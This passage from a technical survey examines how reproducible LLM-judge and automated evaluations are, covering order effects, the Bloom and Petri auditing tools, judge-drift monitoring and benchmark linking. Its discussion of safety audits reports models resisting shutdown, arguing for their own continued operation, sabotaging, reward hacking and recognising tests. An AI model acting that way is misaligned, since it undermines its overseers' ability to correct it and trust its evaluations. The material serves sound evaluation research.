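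The order of the cases may not be the only cause, though. Jwa and colleagues don't report repeating a run with the same order, and a small difference in one early tip could lead to a different meta-prompt for all later cases. The order may also affect which cases LWE gets right, even when the totals match. In all three runs, LWE judged 72.7% of the Multimodal RewardBench cases correctly with the answers in both orders, but these may not have been the same cases each time.

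### How order alone can change a ranking

These experiments measured the judge's accuracy, not how it ranked two agents graded one after the other. A constructed example shows the danger of ranking agents this way. Agents A and B each submit eight outputs, which the judge scores from 0 to 1. Under the original instructions, A would average 0.80 and B 0.78. After every four outputs, the judge rewrites its instructions and becomes stricter, lowering all later scores by another 0.02.

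If the judge grades A first, A's two batches lose 0 and 0.02, and B's lose 0.04 and 0.06. If it grades B first, B gets the smaller deductions and A gets the larger ones.

| Order | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.80 - 0.01 = 0.79 | 0.78 - 0.05 = 0.73 | A by 0.06 |
| B, then A | 0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.78 - 0.01 = 0.77 | B by 0.02 |

The outputs are the same, and the judge applies its current instructions correctly each time. If each agent has $L$ batches and the judge's deduction grows by $d$ after each batch, the agent graded second loses an extra $Ld$. The ranking changes if that agent's true lead is smaller than $Ld$. With 100 outputs per agent in batches of four, $L$ is 25, so an increase of 0.0008 per batch would cancel a lead of 0.02.

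A judge that grades many outputs in one conversation can also be influenced by its earlier verdicts, even if its instructions stay the same. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern.

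*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models with yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. The earlier answers changed the probability of a no by about five percentage points on average, and five of them had as much effect as fifty. The change was about twice as large when the model was already uncertain about the question.

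The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history. Some of these changes would probably have occurred on a rerun without any history. The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit describes it as a pull toward the earlier answers, but the average score in the paper is negative, and a positive score is defined as a pull toward those answers. Li and Ding found a push away from the previous verdict.

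Grading each output in a new conversation prevents this kind of carryover, but it costs more because the provider can't reuse the processed text of earlier turns. It doesn't help with LWE, because the meta-prompt carries lessons from one conversation to the next.

### What to save so that a grade can be repeated

In the notation $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, the material $C$ now changes from case to case. For case $t$, it consists of the current instructions $M_t$ and the retrieved examples $E_t$:

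$$\hat{y}_t = J(x_t, M_t, E_t) \qquad E_t = R(x_t, D_t) \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, \hat{y}_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the example store at that moment, $R$ is the retrieval step, and $U$ is the instruction update step. In LWE, $U$ changes the instructions only after every fourth case, using the whole batch.

To reproduce a grade, the evaluator has to save everything that determined the judge's examples, $E_t$, and instructions, $M_t$. $E_t$ depends on the contents of the store, the embedding model and its version, the text used for the search, the number of examples and their order in the prompt. $M_t$ depends on $M_{t-1}$ and the previous case, and so on back to the original instructions. The order of the cases can therefore affect the grade, so the evaluator has to save that too.

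The evaluator has to save the instructions at every step, because rerunning the updates from the original instructions and the same case order may not reproduce them. Each update is a call to a language model, which may write something different even at temperature zero. At 10,000 characters each, 312 versions for VL-RewardBench would take up about 3 megabytes. LWE also writes a separate prompt for each case, which also needs to be saved.

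A team that has the complete judge prompt for an output can regrade that output without the example store or the retrieval model. To grade a new output by the same procedure, the team also needs the store, the retrieval model, and the prompts and settings used for the updates.

To repeat an old grade, an evaluator needs a copy of the store from the time of grading, because MemAlign lets users delete or overwrite records when experts change their minds or privacy rules require it. If a record was deleted for privacy reasons, the evaluator may not be allowed to keep that copy, in which case the old grade can't be repeated exactly.

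The order of corrections can also matter. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), a model turns each expert correction into a rule and an example, and the software adds the rule only if it doesn't conflict with the existing ones. If two experts disagree, the earlier rule would presumably stay.

MLflow has a single command for aligning a judge with expert feedback, and its default method is easy to overlook. Microsoft's documentation lists the default as SIMBA, a prompt optimizer, while MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign. The same line of code can therefore produce a judge with one tuned prompt or a judge with a memory, depending on the version.

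*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) treats any change to a judge's model, rubric, prompt template or serving software as a new judge configuration. By that standard, LWE creates a new judge configuration every four cases.

### Freezing, resetting or interleaving

An evaluator who wants to compare agents fairly with such a judge has three main options. The judge can learn on a trial set and then freeze its memory before grading the agents. It can reset to its original memory before grading each agent. Or it can keep learning while it grades the agents' outputs for each task side by side.

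The table gives the number of model calls for an LWE-style judge that scores single outputs, with 100 tasks and two agents. Grading takes one call per output. While the judge is learning, feedback takes another call per output, and rewriting its instructions takes one call after every four outputs. Writing an evaluation prompt takes one call per task if the agents share it and one per output if they don't. The counts for freezing are based on a trial set of 40 outputs.

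| Option | Calls for two agents | Extra calls for a third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze after a trial set | 430 | 100 |
| Reset for each agent | 650 | 325 |
| Interleave the agents | 550 | about 775, to grade all three again |

LWE shows the model the answers before it writes the criteria. To share an evaluation prompt, LWE would have to be changed so that the model writes the criteria from the task alone, as RubricRAG does.

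Freezing the judge holds every agent to the same standard and lets an evaluator add another agent later without regrading the others, but the judge no longer learns from new kinds of failure. Jwa and colleagues don't report testing LWE's final meta-prompt on new cases, so how well LWE works when frozen is unknown. They also tested a prompt that an optimizer had tuned on 20 to 40 labeled cases and then left unchanged. Its accuracy was 73.0% and 82.1% on the two benchmarks, compared with 74.5% and 79.9% for LWE, so a judge doesn't necessarily need to keep learning during the test to do well.

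Resetting is simple and lets different teams grade different agents. In the constructed example, it gives A 0.79 and B 0.77, which preserves the true gap, but only because the judge becomes stricter at the same rate for both agents. Suppose A's first reports contain many unsupported claims, and the judge writes a rule against them. B makes such claims less often, so the judge never writes the rule for B and misses the few that B does make. The two agents are then graded by different standards, and the gap between their scores comes partly from what the judge learned while grading each one. Resetting is therefore the weakest of the three options for comparing agents, unless the store is fixed and the judge learns nothing while grading.

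With interleaving, the judge grades both agents' outputs for each task under the same instructions. In the example, every batch would contain two outputs from each agent, and the averages would be 0.77 for A and 0.75 for B. The evaluator needs all the outputs before grading starts. The scores are comparable only within that run, so adding a third agent later requires regrading the first two.

If the judge grades several outputs in one conversation, the order within each group matters too. Rotating four agents through the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC puts each agent in every position once, but B comes right after A in three of the four. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also put each agent in every position once, and each agent comes right after every other agent exactly once. This is called a Williams design, and it takes no more calls than rotation. In simulations by Li and Ding,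 a judge modeled on Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best of six items 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with a Williams design than with random orders, while a judge modeled on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gain. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) also recommends balanced orders but warns that they average out a judge's preferences without correcting them.

Even when the grading order is balanced or shuffled, a comparison of two agents can depend on how quality is averaged. Li and Ding define an agent's quality as its average on the log-odds scale, where a pass probability of 50% is 0. Suppose all of agent B's outputs are at -1, a pass probability of 27%, while half of A's are at -3 (5%) and half at 1 (73%). Their quality is equal by this definition, but A passes 39% of the time and B 27%. More grading makes that difference look more certain. In Li and Ding's simulations with two groups of equal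 quality, a standard test on pass rates gave a false positive 18% of the time with 30 gradings per item and 55% of the time with 150. They recommend fitting a statistical model that estimates quality on the log-odds scale. The right measure depends on the claim, however. An evaluator who wants to know how many outputs are acceptable should use pass rates, and by that measure A is better.

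## Evaluations that generate new test scenarios

Even when the judge's instructions stay fixed, the test changes if a language model writes new scenarios for every run. Bloom, an open-source tool Anthropic released in December 2025, generates scenarios this way to measure how often a model shows a particular behavior, such as resisting shutdown. Two runs with identical settings can put the model in different situations, so it matters how closely the results agree.

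### From a behavior description to a rate

A Bloom evaluation starts with a written description of a behavior. One example is delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a person's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages that turn the description into a number:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any example transcripts, then explains what the behavior is, how it arises and why it matters.
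2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user and the standing instructions for the target, which is the model under test. A scenario might involve a lonely man who tells a companion app that his cat sends him thoughts.
3. Rollout: a model that later versions of the tool call the auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. The conversation ends when it reaches a turn limit or the auditor decides that the behavior has appeared.
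4. Judgment: a judge reads the transcript and scores the behavior from 1 to 10. Another model call summarizes the whole suite of conversations.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations (rollouts) that score 7 or more:

$$R = \frac{\text{rollouts scoring 7 or more}}{\text{all rollouts}}$$

If 23 of 100 rollouts score at least 7, the rate is 23%.

The auditor adapts to the target's replies. If the target gently questions the story about the cat, the man may offer proof. If the target plays along, he may say he is giving up his medication on the cat's advice. Two models can therefore start from the same scenario and end up in quite different conversations.

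### What the evaluation seed fixes

Bloom's evaluation seed is a configuration file with the behavior description, example transcripts, choice of models and settings such as the turn limit. Unlike the numeric seed in most software, it does not make the program repeat the same random choices, so running Bloom twice from one seed can produce different scenarios, user messages, tool results and verdicts.

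Anthropic nevertheless describes Bloom as "maintaining reproducibility through the evaluation seed" and asks researchers to cite the seed with every result. Another team can use the seed to repeat the procedure, but the second run may not contain the same scenarios, so the seed doesn't make results on individual scenarios reproducible. Whether the team would get a similar elicitation rate has to be tested, and the answer may differ between behaviors.

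Bloom has a stricter option for single-turn tests, in which the ideation model writes the prompts and the auditor sends them word for word to every target. Gupta and colleagues recommend this option when an evaluator needs identical prompts, but it can't test behavior that emerges only over a longer conversation.

### Three suites for each model and behavior

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for delusional sycophancy, self-preservation, sabotage under instruction, and bias toward themselves when acting as neutral judges. They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behavior, or 19,200 rollouts in total. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the users and judged the transcripts.

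They report that the elicitation rate generally varied little between suites, but some rates had almost no room to vary. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a rate of 0% on two of the four behaviors. A standard deviation from only three suites is also very imprecise. If the rates follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from about half to six times the measured value.

If rollouts are independent and the true rate is 50%, the rate measured in a suite of 100 rollouts has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Pooling three suites reduces that to 2.9 points, so two models with rates near 50% would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. On self-preservation, Opus 4.1 had a rate of 85% and Claude Sonnet 4 had 82%, so their order could easily change in another run. Opus 4.5's rate of 10% was clearly lower than both.

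Bloom also detected large differences that the researchers had created on purpose. They used standing instructions to give models ten unusual habits and compared each model with and without the instructions. The rates differed clearly for every habit except self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often. For example, the rate of defending the dignity of inanimate objects was about 70% with the instructions and near zero without them.

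### Unstable scenarios and unstable judges

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times to find out which ones give unstable results. Scores varied little for scenarios with a high or low average and much more for those in the middle. They found the same pattern among slightly altered versions of the same scenario. This is partly because scores that average close to 1 or 10 can't vary much on a scale from 1 to 10.

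*AgentLens* (2026) found something similar for a coding agent. Over five runs, the agent always passed 15 of 32 test cases, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. The agent used a mid-range model, chosen to expose such variation, so a much stronger or weaker model would probably have fewer mixed results.

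Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a lot, especially on self-preservation. On a separate set of 40 transcripts, Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5's. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by correcting mistakes made by Claude models, which probably gave those models an advantage.

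### Changing the model that writes the scenarios

When Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias, the slant of the questions differed systematically by model. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Letting the model search the web while writing questions also made most of them neutral.

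They classified the questions but don't report how the mix of types affected any target's elicitation rate. A change in the mix could reverse a ranking, for example if model A shows bias mostly on politically charged questions while model B is less sensitive to the type of question.

| | Rate on charged questions | Rate on neutral questions | Suite with 80% charged questions | Suite with 10% charged questions |
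|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 33% | 8.5% |
| Model B | 25% | 15% | 23% | 16% |

Model A looks more biased in one suite and less biased in the other, although neither model has changed. Generating more questions with the same ideation model wouldn't change the mix of questions.

### Changing the model that plays the user

The auditor can change the result even when the scenarios are fixed. Gupta and colleagues gave four auditors the same scenarios for three of the unusual habits and kept Opus 4.1 as the judge. For one habit, becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, the modified model scored only about 1 point higher than the normal one with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about 6 points higher with the other auditors.

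Scores in tests of customer-service agents and other assistants can also change with the simulated user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, although the paper calls the simulated user's effect minimal because the standard deviation was 2.2 points.

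A simulated user that treats all agents alike would at least preserve their ranking. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested unequal treatment by making a simulated user give one agent more favorable feedback. The agents' scores and ranks changed, but none of four existing methods for checking simulated users detected the favoritism.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, compared the effects of the target, auditor and judge by running many combinations of models on a fixed set of eight Norwegian safety scenarios. The target accounted for the largest share of the variance in scores (0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). Each share excludes variance due to the other two factors, so the shares don't add up to 1. Judges differed mostly in strictness, so the researchers expect much of the judge's effect to cancel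 out when targets share a judge, as leniency does with a shared rubric. But using a different auditor can change the gap between targets.

### How stable the rankings were

Anthropic says model rankings stayed largely consistent when researchers changed Bloom's settings. The evidence comes from a test of whether four Claude models favor themselves. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if all the models have the same average rank. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for the reasoning effort of the models that run the evaluation.

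These results support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was usually the least biased of the four models, but they provide little evidence about the order of the other three. With four models, W is at least 0.60 whenever one model ranks last in every setting, even if the other three have no consistent order. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly all settings, so it alone could account for almost all the agreement behind the first two values. The value of 0.38 is below 0.60, so Sonnet 4.5 can't have been alone in last place at every level of reasoning effort, although Gupta and colleagues say it remained the least biased.

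### Petri and the move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic's other tool of this kind, Petri, is for finding unexpected behavior rather than measuring how often a known behavior occurs. People write its scenarios as short instructions that leave the auditor a lot of freedom. In one scenario, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants help with a reckless plan. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a softer approach, with the failed attempt still in its own context but removed from the target's.

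This makes Petri good at finding weaknesses, but its scores are hard to interpret as frequencies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran every target through the same 181 instructions with two auditors and three judges. It warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the instructions could elicit a given behavior.

Small changes to the auditor's background material can have large effects on scores. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 (out of 10) for one auditor-target pair. Giving it transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the average for all four pairs, in one case from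 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors they tested.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic integrated Petri with Bloom in the same release. The combined tool, Petri Bloom, generates scenarios from a behavior description and runs them with Petri's auditor. By default, the auditor can't go back and try again, so each rollout follows a single line of conversation.

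### Fresh scenarios or a frozen suite

An evaluator can generate new scenarios for every run or generate one suite and reuse it. New scenarios sample the behavior more broadly, and a model can't pass by having memorized them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tells its Petri auditor to invent a new scenario rather than reuse a known template. But a model may still recognize the style of generated tests. Gupta and colleagues found that newer Claude models often recognized that they were being tested, and they warn that this could become more common if Bloom's scenarios end up in training data.

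A frozen suite gives every model the same starting scenarios, which makes comparisons more precise. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a target shows the behavior in scenario $s$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all the scenarios the generator could write. With one rollout in each of $N$ independently drawn scenarios, the variance of the elicitation rate is

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N} = \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_s)}{N}$$

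The first term on the right is the variation between runs of a typical frozen suite, and the second comes from the choice of scenarios. Suppose the probability is 0.9 in half of all scenarios and 0.1 in the other half. With 100 scenarios, the rate has a standard deviation of 5 points if every run uses fresh scenarios and about 3 points if the suite is frozen.

Rerunning a frozen suite doesn't reduce the error from the choice of scenarios, just as repeated grading on one rubric doesn't reduce the error from the choice of rubric. The scenario error has a standard deviation of 4 points here. Comparing two models on the same suite cancels only the part of this error that affects both equally.

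*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran a model and four fine-tuned versions of it through the same 1,500 Petri scenarios and calculated the difference between each version's score and the original model's on every scenario. The average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 on the 10-point scale. The scenarios covered 15 kinds of failure, and scores for the same kind tended to be similar, so the paper warns that error bars are too narrow if they treat all 1,500 differences as independent.

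Frozen suites still need repeat runs. Gautam and colleagues ran their eight scenarios ten times and concluded that the score had stabilized to within about one point out of 100. For targets with normal safety training, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But the ten-run average includes those nine runs, so the two scores are bound to be close. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, a gap of 8.3 points for a single run implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the ten-run average. A difference of 5 points between two targets, the low end of what Gautam and colleagues want to detect, could then easily be due to chance.

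### Thirty-six frozen scenarios

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) shows how a frozen suite works in practice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to argue for its own continued operation. They wanted to know which training texts made the behavior carry over to new situations.

They asked Petri Bloom for 40 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and it produced 36 valid ones. They froze these and used them for every trained model. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the scenarios, held conversations of up to eight turns and scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. A model's result is its average score over the 36 scenarios.

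To measure the remaining noise, they audited one trained model three times on the frozen suite. The three averages had a standard deviation of 0.216 points, which combines variation from the target, the auditor and the judge. If the noise is independent between scenarios, the standard deviation for a single scenario is about 1.3 points.

By this estimate, two models audited once each would need to differ by about 0.6 points for the gap to exceed ordinary audit noise. In one comparison, models averaged 7.6 after training on one set of texts and 7.7 after training on another, which de la Fuente and Conmy sensibly treat as about equal. The noise estimate is rough because it comes from three audits of one model, and a model with scores closer to the middle of the scale might vary more.

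The estimate also doesn't account for the choice of scenarios. Another 36 scenarios could have favored a different training method, and the researchers didn't generate a second set to check. Freezing the scenarios doesn't control for changes between sessions. In a separate test of harmful behavior in the same study, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two methods shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested both in one session.

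### How Petri Bloom stores and reuses a suite

According to Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, the current tool, Petri Bloom, saves each scenario as a text file in a folder called `scenarios/seeds`. In this tool, "seed" can therefore mean either a single scenario or the configuration that generates the suite. If the scenarios already exist, the generation command stops with an error unless the user adds `--overwrite`. Users can edit the files and run the evaluation on them again. A repeat evaluation thus reuses the old scenarios by default, whereas Anthropic described the original Bloom as producing different ones on each run.

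Petri Bloom also generates the judge's rubric for the behavior and saves it in `scenarios/dimensions`. Regenerating a suite with `--overwrite` replaces both the scenarios and the rubric, so a change in the elicitation rate could come from either. To measure the effect of new scenarios alone, an evaluator has to restore the old rubric before running the evaluation.

Two teams with identical saved folders can still run different tests. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users choose the auditor, target and judge when they start an evaluation, along with options such as the turn limit.

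Sharing only the name of a behavior is even less reliable. Petri Bloom comes with more than 20 behavior descriptions, but each team has to generate its own scenarios from them. The command for copying a behavior from another project copies its description and examples, but the documentation doesn't mention whether it also copies the scenarios. A team that wants the same suite should therefore copy the entire folder.

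## Comparing scores over time and across benchmarks

Suppose a team grades a sample of its agent's work every month with what it believes to be the same rubric and judge. The average score falls from 0.74 in March to 0.66 in May. The agent may have become worse, the provider may have updated the judge, or a colleague may have edited the rubric. If the team guesses wrong, it could roll back an agent that had not become worse or ignore a real decline.

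### Grading old outputs again

The simplest check is to have the current judge regrade the March outputs. If they still average 0.74, the agent's newer work is probably worse. If they now average 0.66, the whole drop comes from the grading. Judge drift is a change in grading caused by a new model version or prompt. An anchor set is the fixed set of items that an evaluator regrades to detect it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this check into a continuous monitor. The monitor tracks the judge's scores for new work and raises a system alarm if quality seems to have dropped. In the main setup, after every five new items, the current judge also regrades one item drawn at random from 200 anchors that people have already scored. The anchors and their human scores are fixed, so changes in the system being tested can't affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts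 by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

Comparing the new judge's scores with the old judge's saved scores for the same anchors is enough to detect the shift. Human scores also show whether the new judge is closer to people's standards than the old one or further from them.

### A test that allows constant checking

Teams often monitor a judge by testing its recent scores at the 5% significance level whenever a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Li ran such a rolling test on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant responses and 67% of the streams of summaries.

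Li's method works like a series of bets. For each anchor, let $y$ be the judge's score and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1, and rescale the gap to $g = (y-h+1)/2$. Let $g_0$ be the average of $g$ under the original judge. The software starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After anchor $n$, the capital is

$$W_n = W_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_n (g_0 - g_n)\bigr)$$

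where the software chooses the stake $\lambda_n$ from earlier results only and keeps it small enough that the capital can't become negative. A matching bet, with the sign reversed, covers a judge that has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, $g_n$ averages $g_0$, so each bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying its starting capital by 100. Five rubrics and two directions make ten bets, so the chance that any of them ever does this is at most 10%, however often the team looks at the results.

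If the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.10 lower, $g$ falls by 0.05. With a stake of 1, the capital then grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 new items. Real scores are noisier, and the software adjusts its stake as it goes. In Li's tests without any change, the anchors raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams for each dataset.

### Two changes of judge

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with the change after item 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition.

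Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of responses and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It missed the change in the other ten, but never attributed it to the system. This is a weak test of attribution because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it.

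A stricter scoring prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better test because it lowers the scores of unchanged work. For responses, it lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15, and the monitor attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams. For summaries, the drop was larger, and the monitor attributed it to the judge in all 120 streams.

In half of those 120 streams, Li had also made the system worse. The monitor is designed to attribute the problem to the judge when both alarms go off close together, because the scores behind the system alarm are then unreliable. The agent may also have gotten worse in such cases, so the team still has to check its work with a judge it trusts.

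### When the system alarm comes first

A harsher judge lowers the scores of both new work and anchors. If the alarm for the system's scores goes off long before the alarm for the anchor scores, the team will wrongly blame the agent for the drop.

Li shows this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25. On the responses data, with 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 items, the anchors took a median of 420 items to detect the drop. The system alarm typically came about 300 items earlier, and the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors and one regrading every five items, the median fell to 120 items and there were no wrong attributions. On the summaries data, wrong attributions fell from 58 to 5 of 60 streams.

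Waiting longer before issuing a verdict also reduces the number of times the system is wrongly identified as the cause. Under the stricter prompt, the monitor made this error in 29 of 120 response streams when it waited 50 more items for the anchors to respond after a system alarm, and in 10 when it waited 300. The longer wait also delays confirmation of a real decline.

### What an anchor set can miss

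Anchors detect only changes that affect scores on the anchor items. Suppose 10% of the anchors contain code and a new judge scores code 0.20 lower. The average over all anchors falls by only 0.02, but the score of an agent that only writes code falls by 0.20. Li's monitor pools the anchors across topics, so it is weak at detecting such a change. The tests used single responses and summaries, so we don't know how many anchors a judge of long agent trajectories would need.

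Specially chosen anchors can make a change in a judge's strictness look larger than it is for ordinary work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors, half of which were selected for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On 220 other proposals, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

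An anchor set also can't show whether the grader ran on every attempt, because regrading saved conversations tests only the grader itself. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found ungraded attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialized one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The grader worked, but the general-purpose scaffold often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger it. Only 51% of that scaffold's attempts were graded, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded them, the two scaffolds tied.

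Finally, human scores can become outdated as people's criteria drift. The judge's scores may then move further from the human anchor scores because a team has deliberately given the judge a better standard.

### Converting a score from one version to another

Suppose the team discovers that a colleague released a new version of the rubric in April. The judge grades the anchor outputs under both versions, and they average 0.70 under the old one and 0.62 under the new one. If the new version lowers every score by the same amount, the team can convert May's score to the old scale:

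$$0.66 + (0.70 - 0.62) = 0.74$$

That equals the March score, so there is no sign that the agent changed. This method is called linking by common items.

The conversion has its own error. If the differences between the two scores for each anchor have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average shift over 50 anchors has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.014. The converted score is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, before counting other noise. Using more anchors reduces this error, while grading more of the agent's work does not help. The error cancels when the team compares two converted scores, but not when it compares a converted score with an old one.

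The larger problem is assuming that every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the new version deducts 0.16 from every patch that doesn't add a test, and changes nothing else. Half of the anchor patches add tests, so the average still falls by 0.08. Two agents each score 0.66 under the new version.

| Agent | Score under new version | Converted with the average shift | Actual score under old version |
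|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds tests | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Never adds tests | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The converted score is 0.08 too high for one agent and 0.08 too low for the other. No formula based only on the new average can fix this, because the same new score corresponds to two different old scores. The team could calculate a separate shift for each type of patch, but only if it knows which difference between patches matters and has enough anchors of each type. If it saved the March outputs, regrading them all under the new rubric is safer than converting the scores.

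### When conversion works in practice

Converting average scores from one judge model to another can work well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as judges of student essays. All five changes shifted the scores, and the largest shift would have made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Recalibrating on anchor essays reduced the apparent decline to 0.1 points, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

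One provider withdrew a judge partway through that study. An evaluator who hasn't saved the old judge's anchor scores before it is withdrawn can't calculate the shift.

Zhang and Yang found changes between model versions that no score conversion could correct. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals. Its scores no longer distinguished between most of the proposals, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. The score gap between the two Gemma versions changed direction depending on the quality of the proposals.

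Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the level of the scores moved, regrading the items if their order changed, and not using the new judge if it gives nearly everything the same score. They estimate that about 200 calls on a varied anchor set are enough to tell these cases apart, although they finalized the thresholds after seeing some of the data. They then applied the fixed thresholds to two later pairs of models.

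A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successive releases of MiniMax models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* and found no robust gain from one release to the next.

Changing the grader on an agent benchmark can shift the scores without affecting the ranking, or it can change both. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), fixing a faulty grader lowered the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent, so subtracting the average drop from every agent's old score would leave some scores off by almost 5 points. The fix also changed which agents were in the leading group.

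### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators can also link two benchmarks that have no items in common if some models have been tested on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method.

The index uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

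$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on a benchmark called WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

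A small example shows how the linking works. Assume that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | not tested | 50% |
| R | 73% | 27% |

By the formula, R's capability is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. P's capability equals the difficulty of the first benchmark and Q's equals that of the second, so Q is 20 points more capable than P, even though they have the same score and no benchmark in common.

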